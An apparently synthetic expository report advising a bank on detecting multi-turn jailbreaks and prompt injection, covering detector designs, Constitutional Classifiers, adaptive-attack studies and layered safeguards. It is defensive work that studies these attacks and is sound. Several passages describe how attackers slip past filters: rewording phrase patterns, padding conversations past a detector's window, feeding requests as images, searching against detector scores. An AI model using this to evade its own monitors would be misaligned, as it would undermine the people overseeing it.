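Conversations about the same goal, like variants of one stored attack, may tend to end the same way. This could widen the margin of error on the 10% from 3.4 percentage points to nearly 8. Uchibeke found this kind of clustering, with one contestant's session responsible for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. The bank should therefore calculate its confidence interval by goal.

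Next, the bank can correct for the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship as:

measured success rate = t × a + e × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and e is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Solving for a gives (measured rate − e) / (t − e). If t is 90% and e is 5% in the bank's human check, the true rates are about 5.9% with the filters on and 23.5% with them off. The filters would then have prevented about 75% of successes instead of 60%.

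The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both tests. A filter can change the kind of answers that get through, so people should check a sample of answers from each test. A judge can be equally accurate in both tests and still make the comparison misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. It reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other because it overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second.

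The bank can't predict how many attacks will succeed each day from even a carefully corrected rate, because the number also depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and how long they persist. The bank also can't extend the result to more tries by assuming that each conversation has a 10% chance of success. Under that assumption, at least one of 20 conversations would succeed 88% of the time, but in the example all five attempts failed for 42 of the 60 goals, and for some goals hundreds might fail.

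If none of the 60 goals succeeded, that wouldn't prove the assistant was safe. The true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, even for goals and attackers like those in the test. Uchibeke reports no forbidden payments in 69,297 tests with the payment check on, but the attacks came from only 790 sessions. The more cautious upper limit is therefore 0.38% of sessions, although the number of tests alone would suggest a rate below 0.005%.

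The bank should repeat the test with the same goals, budget and judge whenever the filters, the answering model or its settings change. It should also add some new goals each time, because a team that keeps fixing failures on the same 60 goals can improve its score without making the assistant much harder to attack.

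## Checking whole conversations instead of single messages

To take account of earlier messages, the bank could send the conversation history to its existing filter, keep a running score that each message updates, or train a detector on whole conversations.

### False alarms per conversation

Suppose the bank's filter blocks 1% of harmless messages, and each block ends the conversation. If the errors are independent, a harmless five-message conversation gets through with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. The filter therefore wrongly stops about 4.9% of conversations, or about 980 of the bank's 20,000 a day.

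But errors within a conversation are usually related. A customer who is worried about a cloned card uses similar words in every message, so a filter that blocks one message will probably block others. In the extreme case, every message in a conversation gets the same verdict, and the 1,000 false blocks fall in only 200 conversations, or 1%. The real number of affected conversations could be anywhere from 200 to 1,000, and it can't be calculated from the rate per message.

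The rate per message is even less informative for a filter that receives the history, because its five checks cover overlapping text. The bank should therefore base the threshold on the rate per conversation. It can record the highest score in each harmless conversation, then choose a threshold that only 1% of these conversations exceed. With 140,000 conversations a week, that would be 1,400 false alarms, or 200 a day. This method works no matter how the errors are related.

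Longer conversations are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If errors are independent and a threshold wrongly flags 0.2% of messages, it wrongly stops 1% of five-message conversations and 3.9% of twenty-message ones. A bank with some very long conversations should check the false positive rate for those separately and may need a different threshold for them.

Ending a conversation is also worse for the customer than blocking one message, which the customer can rephrase. Mishra and colleagues recommend responding in steps. The assistant would first warn the user and ask what they want. It could next require extra authentication or search a more restricted set of documents, then switch to a more cautious model. It would end the conversation only if the risk persisted. A customer with a cloned card would probably accept a request to log in again more readily than a refusal.

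### Sending the history to an existing filter

This design needs the least new software because the application already sends the history to the answering model, but the filter has to process much more text. If all exchanges are equally long, checking a five-message conversation after every message means processing 15 exchanges instead of five, and a ten-message conversation means processing 55 instead of ten. The server can save some of that work by reusing its results for earlier text, as Uber does with its policy.

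Checking a whole conversation can still be quick. Mishra and colleagues timed the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 at 84 milliseconds for a transcript with eight user messages.

Adding the conversation history can also make a filter worse. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, tested the same version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the history. They set its threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations, then counted the share of attack conversations in which the user saw at least one harmful answer. The history made the filter worse on all four sets of machine-written attacks. On one of these sets, written by a Gemini model, the share rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. On a set of human-written attacks, the share fell from 40.7% to 37.2%, but that is a difference of only three attacks out of 86 and could easily be chance.

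One possible reason is dilution, since the harmful part of a long conversation is a small share of the text and the harmless part may pull the score down. But this seems to depend on the filter. Mishra and colleagues gave full transcripts to two filters and used AUROC to measure how well each separated attacks from harmless conversations. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On conversations with human-written attacks, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and a small version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.997.

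The filter may have achieved that near-perfect result partly by recognising differences in style, because the attacks came from one public collection and the harmless conversations from another. The bank should test its own filter on both single messages and whole conversations before paying to process the extra text.

### Keeping a running score

A running score combines the scores of single messages, so the system doesn't have to process the whole conversation again. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why averaging those scores fails. If every message scores 0.5, the average is still 0.5 after twenty messages. An average also can't exceed the highest single score, so if every message stays below the threshold, the conversation does too.

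Giving later messages more weight doesn't help. In the five-message attack on the bank, the scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6. If the weights rise evenly from 1 to 2, the weighted average is 0.39, well below the last message's score.

Corll instead adds to the highest score:

conversation score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages that look suspicious + bonuses

The system adds bonuses for suspicious phrases of several kinds, for scores that keep rising and for near-repeats of the same message. It caps the total at 1 and blocks at 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase now total 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the system blocks the conversation. A conversation with one suspicious message among four scores about 0.61 and passes.

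In Corll's test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Many of the false alarms involved role-play, fiction or discussions of what AI can do. At the bank, the same rate would flag about 240 harmless conversations a day. The method doesn't need a language model, which Corll estimates would add 100 to 500 milliseconds per request.

The weakness is in the message scores, which Corll's system assigns by looking for set phrases, such as claims that an administrator has approved something. It caught nothing in two other collections, which contained gradual escalation and social engineering in innocent-sounding language. Corll left both out of the main results because he considered them beyond what phrase matching can do. Corll assembled most of the 588 attack conversations from known attack phrases, so the 90.8% is little evidence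 of how the system would perform against an attacker who avoids those phrases.

The result also depends on an arbitrary number, which the formula sets to 0.45. On the tuning data, raising that number from 0.375 to 0.4 would increase recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks whose messages score 0.3 would reach the 0.7 threshold together. Real attacks would probably be less uniform.

Scores from a language model could pick up subtler signs. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence in which a model rates each request from 1 to 5 and the system combines the ratings over time. To reduce false alarms, one version of the instructions has the model consider both a harmless and a harmful reading before scoring. But if the bank's own filter supplied the scores, Corll's formula would block the five-message attack and any worried customer whose scores rose in the same way.

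Mishra and colleagues combine three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether it is refusing less often. A weighted sum of the three did poorly, flagging two-thirds of the harmless conversations when its threshold was set to catch 90% of attacks. The disclosure signal was misleading in one part of the test, where harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing mentioned more names and places than attacks on invented people did.

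A running score can also be slow. Mishra and colleagues' software recalculates its signals over the whole conversation with each message, which took 73 milliseconds per message when the conversation had eight messages and 1.7 seconds when it had 128.

### Training a detector on whole conversations

A trained detector can learn which combinations of messages matter. Mishra and colleagues fed their three signals and a few others into a small neural network, CRA-Net. At its chosen threshold, it wrongly flagged one of 120 harmless conversations in the test. The network itself added 0.2 milliseconds. But the researchers generated both the attacks and the harmless conversations from templates, so CRA-Net may have learned the templates as well as the risk.

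*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger detector from the security company Zscaler. A language model with 278 million parameters first summarizes each message or answer separately as a list of numbers. A smaller network then compares the summaries and can look back at individual words for more detail.

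This avoids much of the computation needed to process a conversation as one long text. A standard language model compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. For 24 messages and answers of 256 tokens each, that is about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Processing each one separately requires about 1.6 million, although the second stage adds some work.

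Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on another 14,038:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, recent turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.87 |
| Zscaler's detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |

Zscaler's detector caught more attacks than Claude Opus 4.7, the best competitor, and had half the false-positive rate. A simpler version that averaged the summaries instead of comparing them caught 75.6% of attacks and flagged 4.6% of harmless conversations. So much of the improvement comes from comparing messages, and averaging fails here much as it does in Corll's formula.

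The test favoured Zscaler's detector in one respect, because many of the harmless conversations came from the same public collections as the detector's training data. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates, but the detector had still learned from similar conversations, while the general-purpose models had no such training. Newer Claude models have since replaced the ones in the table.

The reported precision of 95.9% won't carry over to the bank, because 41.7% of the test conversations were attacks. If ten of the bank's 20,000 daily conversations were escalations, the detector would catch about nine and flag about 560 harmless ones, for a precision of about 1.6%. Even with a detector this good, the bank would need to respond gently to most alarms, because most would be false.

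It also keeps only the latest 24 messages and answers, or about 12 exchanges, and only the first 256 tokens of each. An attacker could push the start of an escalation out of range by chatting for a while, or put the important request at the end of a long message.

### Computing, delay and stored data

The main costs of the three designs differ:

| Design | Computing | Measured or estimated delay | Data |
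|---|---|---|---|
| History sent to an existing filter | Grows with every message | 84 ms for eight user messages with a small filter | The conversation so far |
| Running score from set phrases | Very little | Under 1 ms | A few numbers per conversation |
| Running score from several signals | Grows with every message unless the software saves earlier results | 73 ms per message at eight messages, 1.7 s at 128 | Scores and a record of what the assistant disclosed |
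| Trained detector | One pass per message, plus a small network | 0.2 ms for CRA-Net, in addition to its signals | The conversation or its summaries, plus a large training set |

The timings come from different hardware and software, so they give only a rough idea. The under-one-millisecond figure is Corll's target for this kind of filter.

Checking a live conversation needs little new storage, because the assistant has to keep the history anyway. Improving the filter needs more storage, and somebody has to read a whole conversation to label it. A series of messages can also identify a customer even after the bank has masked names and account numbers. The record of disclosures in Mishra and colleagues' design is sensitive too, since it may list a person's employer, role, location and contact details in one place. They suggest keeping only the riskiest and most recent entries and letting old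 ones fade.

For services that process encrypted messages, *HE-Guardrail* treats the checking of conversation histories as unfinished research.

### Conf-Guard's stopping rule and guarantee

Conf-Guard sets the threshold so that a filter stops a chosen share of attacks in time. It works with any of the three designs, as long as the system scores the conversation after each exchange. Low scores are suspicious in Conf-Guard, the reverse of the bank's filter.

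The assistant writes each answer, but the system holds it back until it has scored the conversation so far, including that answer. If the score is at or below a threshold λ, the system ends the conversation without showing the answer. If the score first falls that low at the fourth answer, the user sees only three. Because the system checks each answer before showing it, users can't watch it appear as the model writes it. Another version decides before the model answers, which saves computing but can't use the answer as evidence.

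To set λ, the bank collects n attack conversations and marks the first harmful answer in each. The system stops an attack in time if it ends the conversation before the user sees that answer. The bank then chooses the share of attacks it wants to stop, γ, and picks the least strict λ that satisfies:

number of collected attacks stopped in time ≥ (n + 1) × γ

With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the right-hand side is 54.9, so the threshold must stop at least 55 of them. In return, the method guarantees that:

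probability of stopping a new attack in time ≥ γ

The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new attack. With fewer than nine collected attacks, the only way to guarantee 90% is to stop every conversation at the start. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 attacks to avoid this. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of collected attacks, so a small set can still give a threshold that falls short of it.

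The guarantee requires the new attack and the collected ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about them. This would hold if the bank drew all of them at random from the same pool of attackers. Attackers may change tactics during a conversation, but the pool must not change after the bank sets the threshold.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the system stops harmless conversations. A system that stopped every conversation immediately would satisfy it, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the score separates attacks from ordinary traffic.

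Zhang and colleagues improved the scores by adding a measure of how unusual an answer is compared with answers from harmless conversations. They then compared Conf-Guard with existing filters on human-written and machine-written attacks. Some attacks targeted an ordinary model, and others a model with instructions to comply, which shows more clearly what the filter itself adds. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when each system stopped 5% of harmless conversations:

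| Attacks | Model | Test attacks | Best existing filter | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Compliant | 89 | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Human-written | Ordinary | 86 | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Written by Gemini | Compliant | 208 | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Written by Gemini | Ordinary | 208 | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Written by GPT | Compliant | 208 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Written by GPT | Ordinary | 208 | 5.8% | 3.8% |

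Conf-Guard did better on five of the six sets, but some of the differences are tiny. The drop from 5.8% to 3.8% represents only four attacks. On the human-written attacks against the compliant model, the difference is eight attacks, and each rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

A guarantee can also be weak in practice. For those human-written attacks, the setting that stopped 5% of harmless conversations guaranteed stopping only 44.5% of attacks, compared with 95% for GPT's attacks on the ordinary model. Stopping 15% of harmless conversations would have cut the success rate of the human-written attacks from 47.2% to 19.1%, but the bank would then interrupt 3,000 harmless conversations a day instead of 1,000.

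In all six rows, the Conf-Guard version that Zhang and colleagues selected used a filter that received only the latest exchange. Its results suggest that a single-turn filter can do fairly well against escalation if it checks the answer and its owner sets the threshold by the number of conversations it stops. They don't show that reading the history helps.

### Real conversations are harder than synthetic ones

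The much higher success rates in the human-written rows may be due as much to the harmless conversations as to the attacks. Those rows used harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models, while the other rows used conversations on everyday topics written by a language model. If real harmless chats look more suspicious, the filter needs a looser threshold to stop only 5% of them, and more attacks get through.

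*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect directly with a detector called GradSafe. GradSafe pairs a message with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the language model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe requests tend to have similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a message by how similar its gradient is to the average for known unsafe requests. GradSafe needs access to the model's parameters, which a bank that rents its model doesn't have.

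The researchers applied GradSafe to the user's messages in groups of one to seven and to all of them together, and kept the highest score for each conversation. They used 537 human-written attacks, first with 183 synthetic harmless conversations and then with 2,000 from WildChat.

With groups of three messages, the AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations but 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. If the bank tuned a detector this way and its customers resembled WildChat's users, the detector would interrupt about 18,000 conversations a day.

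Part of the gap came from length, because the synthetic conversations were mostly short and the researchers hadn't matched their length to that of the attacks. The type of real traffic also matters. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract an assistant's instructions, mixing attacks with three sets of harmless multi-turn conversations. The detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries from one set, 1.2% from another and 3.4% from WildChat, while recall stayed between 98% and 99.1%. The bank's customers probably write less role-play than WildChat's users, so its false positive rate could be lower, but the bank would have to test the detector on its own traffic to find out.

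Sheta and colleagues also found that more context made GradSafe worse:

| Messages scored together | AUROC | Attacks caught with 10% of harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 42.3% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 40.0% |
| All | 0.74 | 32.0% |

The researchers attribute this to dilution by harmless messages. But the order reversed when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring all the messages together worked best, although its AUROC of 0.59 was still poor. Dilution may therefore explain the Llama results but not apply to models in general. Sheta and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of context separately for each model and setting thresholds that account for length.

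GradSafe did worse on Crescendo attacks. On 149 conversations in which Crescendo had succeeded against Llama, scoring one message at a time gave an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. Scoring three at a time gave 0.31, so the attacks usually scored as safer than real harmless chats. The attackers wrote formal, neutral questions, and the harmful material appeared in the model's answers, which GradSafe never received. Llama Guard 3 did even worse when it received only the users' messages, with an AUROC of 0.14 to 0.19.

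This supports the case for checking answers as well as messages, which Anthropic's newer classifier does by reading each answer together with its context.

### Would the results survive attackers who adapt?

None of these results comes from attackers who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it. In Conf-Guard's tests, a language model played the attacker and adjusted its messages in response to the assistant's answers, but it got no feedback from the filter. Crescendo wasn't designed to fool GradSafe either, so an attack that was could presumably do even better.

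Corll's phrase patterns fail when the attacker rewords a message. An attacker could probably evade Mishra and colleagues' signals by staying close to the original subject, or by provoking an occasional refusal so that refusals don't seem to become rarer. Mishra and colleagues suggest clearing an alarm only after the risk has stayed low for some time. That would make it harder for an attacker to stay just below the threshold, but would also prolong a false alarm for an innocent customer.

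Trained detectors can fail on a new kind of attack even if nobody designed it to evade them. When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on four families of attack and tested it on a fifth, its average AUROC was only about 0.65. It scored 0.92 on human-written attacks from outside its training data, but those were all gradual escalations. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work.

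Conf-Guard's guarantee assumes that attacks stay the same, which isn't true of an attacker who learns from being stopped. Zhang and colleagues tested a milder change by setting the threshold with ten attack strategies and then using three others, including Crescendo. The guarantee held in most but not all cases. The bank could collect new attacks and reset λ regularly, but the guarantee would still cover only attackers the bank had already seen.

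The guarantee also applies only to a single conversation, and an attacker can start many. If 5% of attacks succeed and the attempts are independent, someone who starts 14 conversations has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

There is little evidence on adaptive attacks, but *HE-Guardrail* cites a study in which conversation-level guardrails remained substantially vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, particularly adaptive ones such as X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating language models.

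The bank can test this with the red-team plan it already has. Two groups of testers would attack the assistant with the same goals and limits while the new detector is switched on. One group would not know how the detector works, while the other would get a description of it and see each time it stopped them. If the informed group succeeds much more often, the bank should expect the detector's recall to fall as real attackers learn about it.

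## Deciding how much to rely on the filters

No filter will catch everything, so the bank has to decide which harms it can leave mainly to a filter and which need another safeguard.

### The strongest case for filters

The best evidence that filters can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic built them to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has described two generations.

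Sharma and colleagues published the first in 2025. One classifier checked the user's message and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. About 183 active testers attacked an early version, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, nobody reported a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

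A later version, limited to chemical weapons, was practical. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. In an automated test, the protected model refused over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

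*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of classifiers. Attackers had learned to scatter a request through a long prompt or to have the model disguise its answer, and each of the two old classifiers received only one side of the exchange. The researchers replaced them with a single classifier that judges the answer in context as the model writes it. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair.

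To reduce computation, they added a less compute-intensive classifier in front, which sent only about 10% of traffic to the original one. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses numbers that the answering model computes anyway. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of both scores to make the decision.

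People attacked all four designs. The table counts an attack as a serious weakness if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
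| Answer judged in context | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody got the final system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail. The third design did just as well in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether a system passes such a test therefore depends partly on who was invited to attack it.

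The tests found few weaknesses, so the difference between the first two designs could be due to chance. If both were equally easy to break, the second would still look this much better about a quarter of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and the bounty rules also changed between tests.

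Refusals fell by less than the 87% reported in Anthropic's summary, which compares 0.38% with 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, and against that baseline the drop was about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month in shadow mode and includes any requests that the system was right to flag. It is still very low, and at the bank it would amount to 50 blocked messages a day instead of 1,045.

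### Why a bank should not expect the same result

Anthropic's filters look for a narrow set of subjects, and most messages to Claude are unrelated to them. Refusals rise when messages get closer to those subjects, as the first generation of filters showed with its false positives on chemistry questions. A bank's customers, however, ask all day about transfers, cards and loans, which are also the subjects a fraudster would ask about.

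The probe also needs access to the answering model's internal activity, which a bank that rents its model usually doesn't have.

Testing also takes a lot of time and money. At 40 hours a week, 1,736 hours is about 43 weeks of work for one skilled person. In the 2025 programme, Anthropic paid $95,000 in rewards and survey fees, and it also needed staff to run the programme.

The tests also used a definition of success that suits weapons better than banking. Somebody trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten independent steps, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time. Someone who wants another customer's address needs only one answer, so a filter that let through 60% of such requests would be useless.

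### How filters do against attackers who adapt

The study of guardrails that *HE-Guardrail* cites is Wang, Ji and colleagues' *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers put nine guardrails, some of them in two versions, around Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now old. They ran nine kinds of attack and counted a success only when GPT-4o gave the answer the highest score for harm. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded for three of the nine kinds:

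| Filter | Attack prompts already in circulation | ActorAttack (fixed, multi-turn) | X-Teaming (adaptive, multi-turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard, checking answers | 6.1% | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard, checking answers | 2.0% | 14.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 2.3% | 10.7% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 0% | 14.3% | 92% |
| Prompt Guard, checking prompts | 0% | 22.5% | 91% |
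| GradientCuff | 1.6% | 11.8% | 64% |

Several filters worked very well against attacks that people copy from one another. Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 circulating prompts, but it let every X-Teaming attack through. GradientCuff was the only filter that clearly reduced X-Teaming's success rate, but it wrongly blocked 8.3% of ordinary prompts in one test set. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 8,300 of the bank's messages a day.

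Each X-Teaming figure comes from 100 goals, so the differences between 91% and 96% mean little. Newer models might refuse more of the attacks, and newer filters might catch more. For example, Conf-Guard did much better in its own tests, although the attacker in those tests got no feedback from the filter.

In a second comparison, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors for planted instructions. An automated search got past three of these more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

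After every attempt, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score, which a bank would never give a customer. But hiding the score may not help much. The researchers also ran a competition in which over 500 people had only limited feedback, and together they beat every defence they faced. On a selected subset of the same problems, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

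Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business text, and according to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors could not have flagged them without blocking far more harmless text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector on the malicious web pages that had beaten it. The success rate of attacks on one AI agent fell from 91.5% to 0%, but false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. On a second agent, false alarms reached 76.7%. A more careful choice of training examples might have given a better balance, but a bank that patches its filter after each incident could easily undo months of work on false positives.

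Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. If most of the bank's 50 malicious messages a day are copied from the internet, a filter could stop nearly all of them but do little against a patient expert.

### Why miss rates don't multiply

An obvious response is to add another filter. If the input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying suggests that only 1% get past both. But as with the slower second check, the two may make the same mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that check the same input:

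joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is zero, the second term disappears and multiplying the miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate. If the filters have the same miss rate and miss exactly the same attacks, ρ is 1 and the second filter catches no attacks that the first one misses.

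Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for filters that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. With that correlation, the bank's two filters would together miss 4.9% of attacks instead of 1%, or about 2.4 a day instead of one every two days.

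Filters that work in different ways can do better. Yang also paired a judge with 174 fixed text patterns. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, almost exactly what multiplying the two separate miss rates predicts. The probe in Anthropic's final system is useful for a similar reason, because its scores on attacks agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

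A result like 1.3% holds only for attacks like those in the test, and nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the filters. The patterns missed 52.9% of a set of actions from outside their usual subjects, and an attacker who knew the patterns could word messages to avoid them. An attacker who can try repeatedly will look for a message that gets past both filters, so the correlation between the filters' misses depends partly on which messages the attacker chooses.

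Improving one layer may not improve the whole system either. When Yang added more patterns, the pattern layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the extra patterns caught nothing that had got past a group of three judges. The bank should therefore test a new filter by counting the attacks that only that filter stops.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, another old model. Against the first type of attack, one guard model provided nearly all the protection, cutting the success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the others made no clear difference. A second type of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

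Multiplying also underestimated how often the full stack refused harmless prompts. The predicted rate was 60% and the measured rate was 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it.

Some shared weaknesses are easy to predict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if the input filter can't parse a transliterated language, the output filter probably can't either. Filters can also share a weakness to a particular format. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, two text-only filters blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests in plain text, but none when the same requests arrived as pictures, because the filters never received the pictures. On a model that answered most such requests, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with or without a text-only filter, and 2% of the time with a filter that could read images. If the bank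 lets customers send screenshots, adding a second text-only filter would not stop harmful requests inside them.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it an open question whether the layers around AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance. Until somebody answers it, the bank should use only miss rates it has measured on the complete system.

### Why a 1% chance is not small

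Suppose the bank's whole system, including the model's own refusals, stops 99% of attempts at some goal. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 300 attempts, it is 95%. The attempts can come from different people, and at 50 malicious messages a day, the bank receives 100 every two days.

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. The figure is too high for a goal that can't be achieved by trying repeatedly. But an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed, and once they find a method that works, it may work every time.

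The bank can reduce the risk from repeated attempts by acting on blocks, because an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt will usually be blocked many times before succeeding. If the bank suspends the assistant for an account after three blocks, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the third is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

This works only if the bank can link the attempts to one person, so anyone using the assistant without logging in should have no access to accounts and a strict limit on messages. Honest customers can also trigger the rule. If 1,000 false blocks a day fall on a small group of worried customers, as many as 333 conversations could contain three of them. The bank should have somebody review these accounts promptly, and customers should still be able to reach a person and use the rest of the banking app.

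### What should hold when the filter fails

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends planning for failure. According to SecurityBrief UK, it advises assuming that hostile prompts will arrive, and controlling which internal systems an AI component can reach and what actions it can trigger. The Record quotes the NCSC's view that prompt injection "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". The NCSC's recommended steps follow ETSI TS 104 223, a published baseline for AI security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

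The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains why the agency expects prompt injection to remain a problem. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately. A language model receives its instructions and other people's text together, and nothing reliably separates them. The NCSC compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The practical answer is to reduce the model's privileges.

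The assistant should be able to fetch only what the customer could open without it. When a customer logs in, the application gets a customer number from the login system. The search service adds that number to every query, in code that the model can't change, and returns only public pages and that customer's own records. If an attacker then gets the model to search for somebody else's address, the search won't return it, even if the filter missed the attack.

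Permissions also have gaps. A clerk can file a document under the wrong customer, and an answer saved for one person can reach another. Document permissions also can't protect details that are in the system prompt or that the model learned in training, so the bank should keep customer data out of both. Permissions also address only one kind of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes an illustrative calculation in which access control stops 98% of unauthorised retrieval attempts and none of the other attacks. The 98% is an assumption, but it is reasonable to expect no effect on the other attacks, since permissions can't prevent rude replies or bad investment advice.

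**Tools.** If the assistant can only look things up, a successful attack can't move money. If the bank wants it to prepare transfers, the customer should confirm the recipient and amount on a separate screen that the payment system fills in, and the payment system should enforce limits that the model can't raise. In Uchibeke's tests, a check of this kind prevented every forbidden payment.

An assistant that reads uploaded files needs particular care, because the attacker may be someone other than the customer. The bank can withdraw the assistant's access to tools and account records while an outsider's document is in its context. That will make some useful requests impossible, such as paying an invoice directly from an upload.

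Limiting the number of messages per account reduces attempts to get past the filters and slows anyone copying the document store through ordinary-looking questions. A limit of 50 messages a day would affect few customers, because the average conversation has five. Reviewers should look at accounts with unusual message totals as well as at blocked messages, because a gradual attack may succeed without triggering a block.

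**Incident response.** Someone has to be able to switch off a tool, a document or the whole assistant at any hour. The bank then needs the conversation and the retrieved passages to work out what leaked. It should search other conversations for the same method before telling the affected customers. It should also add the attack to its stored tests, along with harmless messages that resemble it, so that the fix doesn't cause new false positives.

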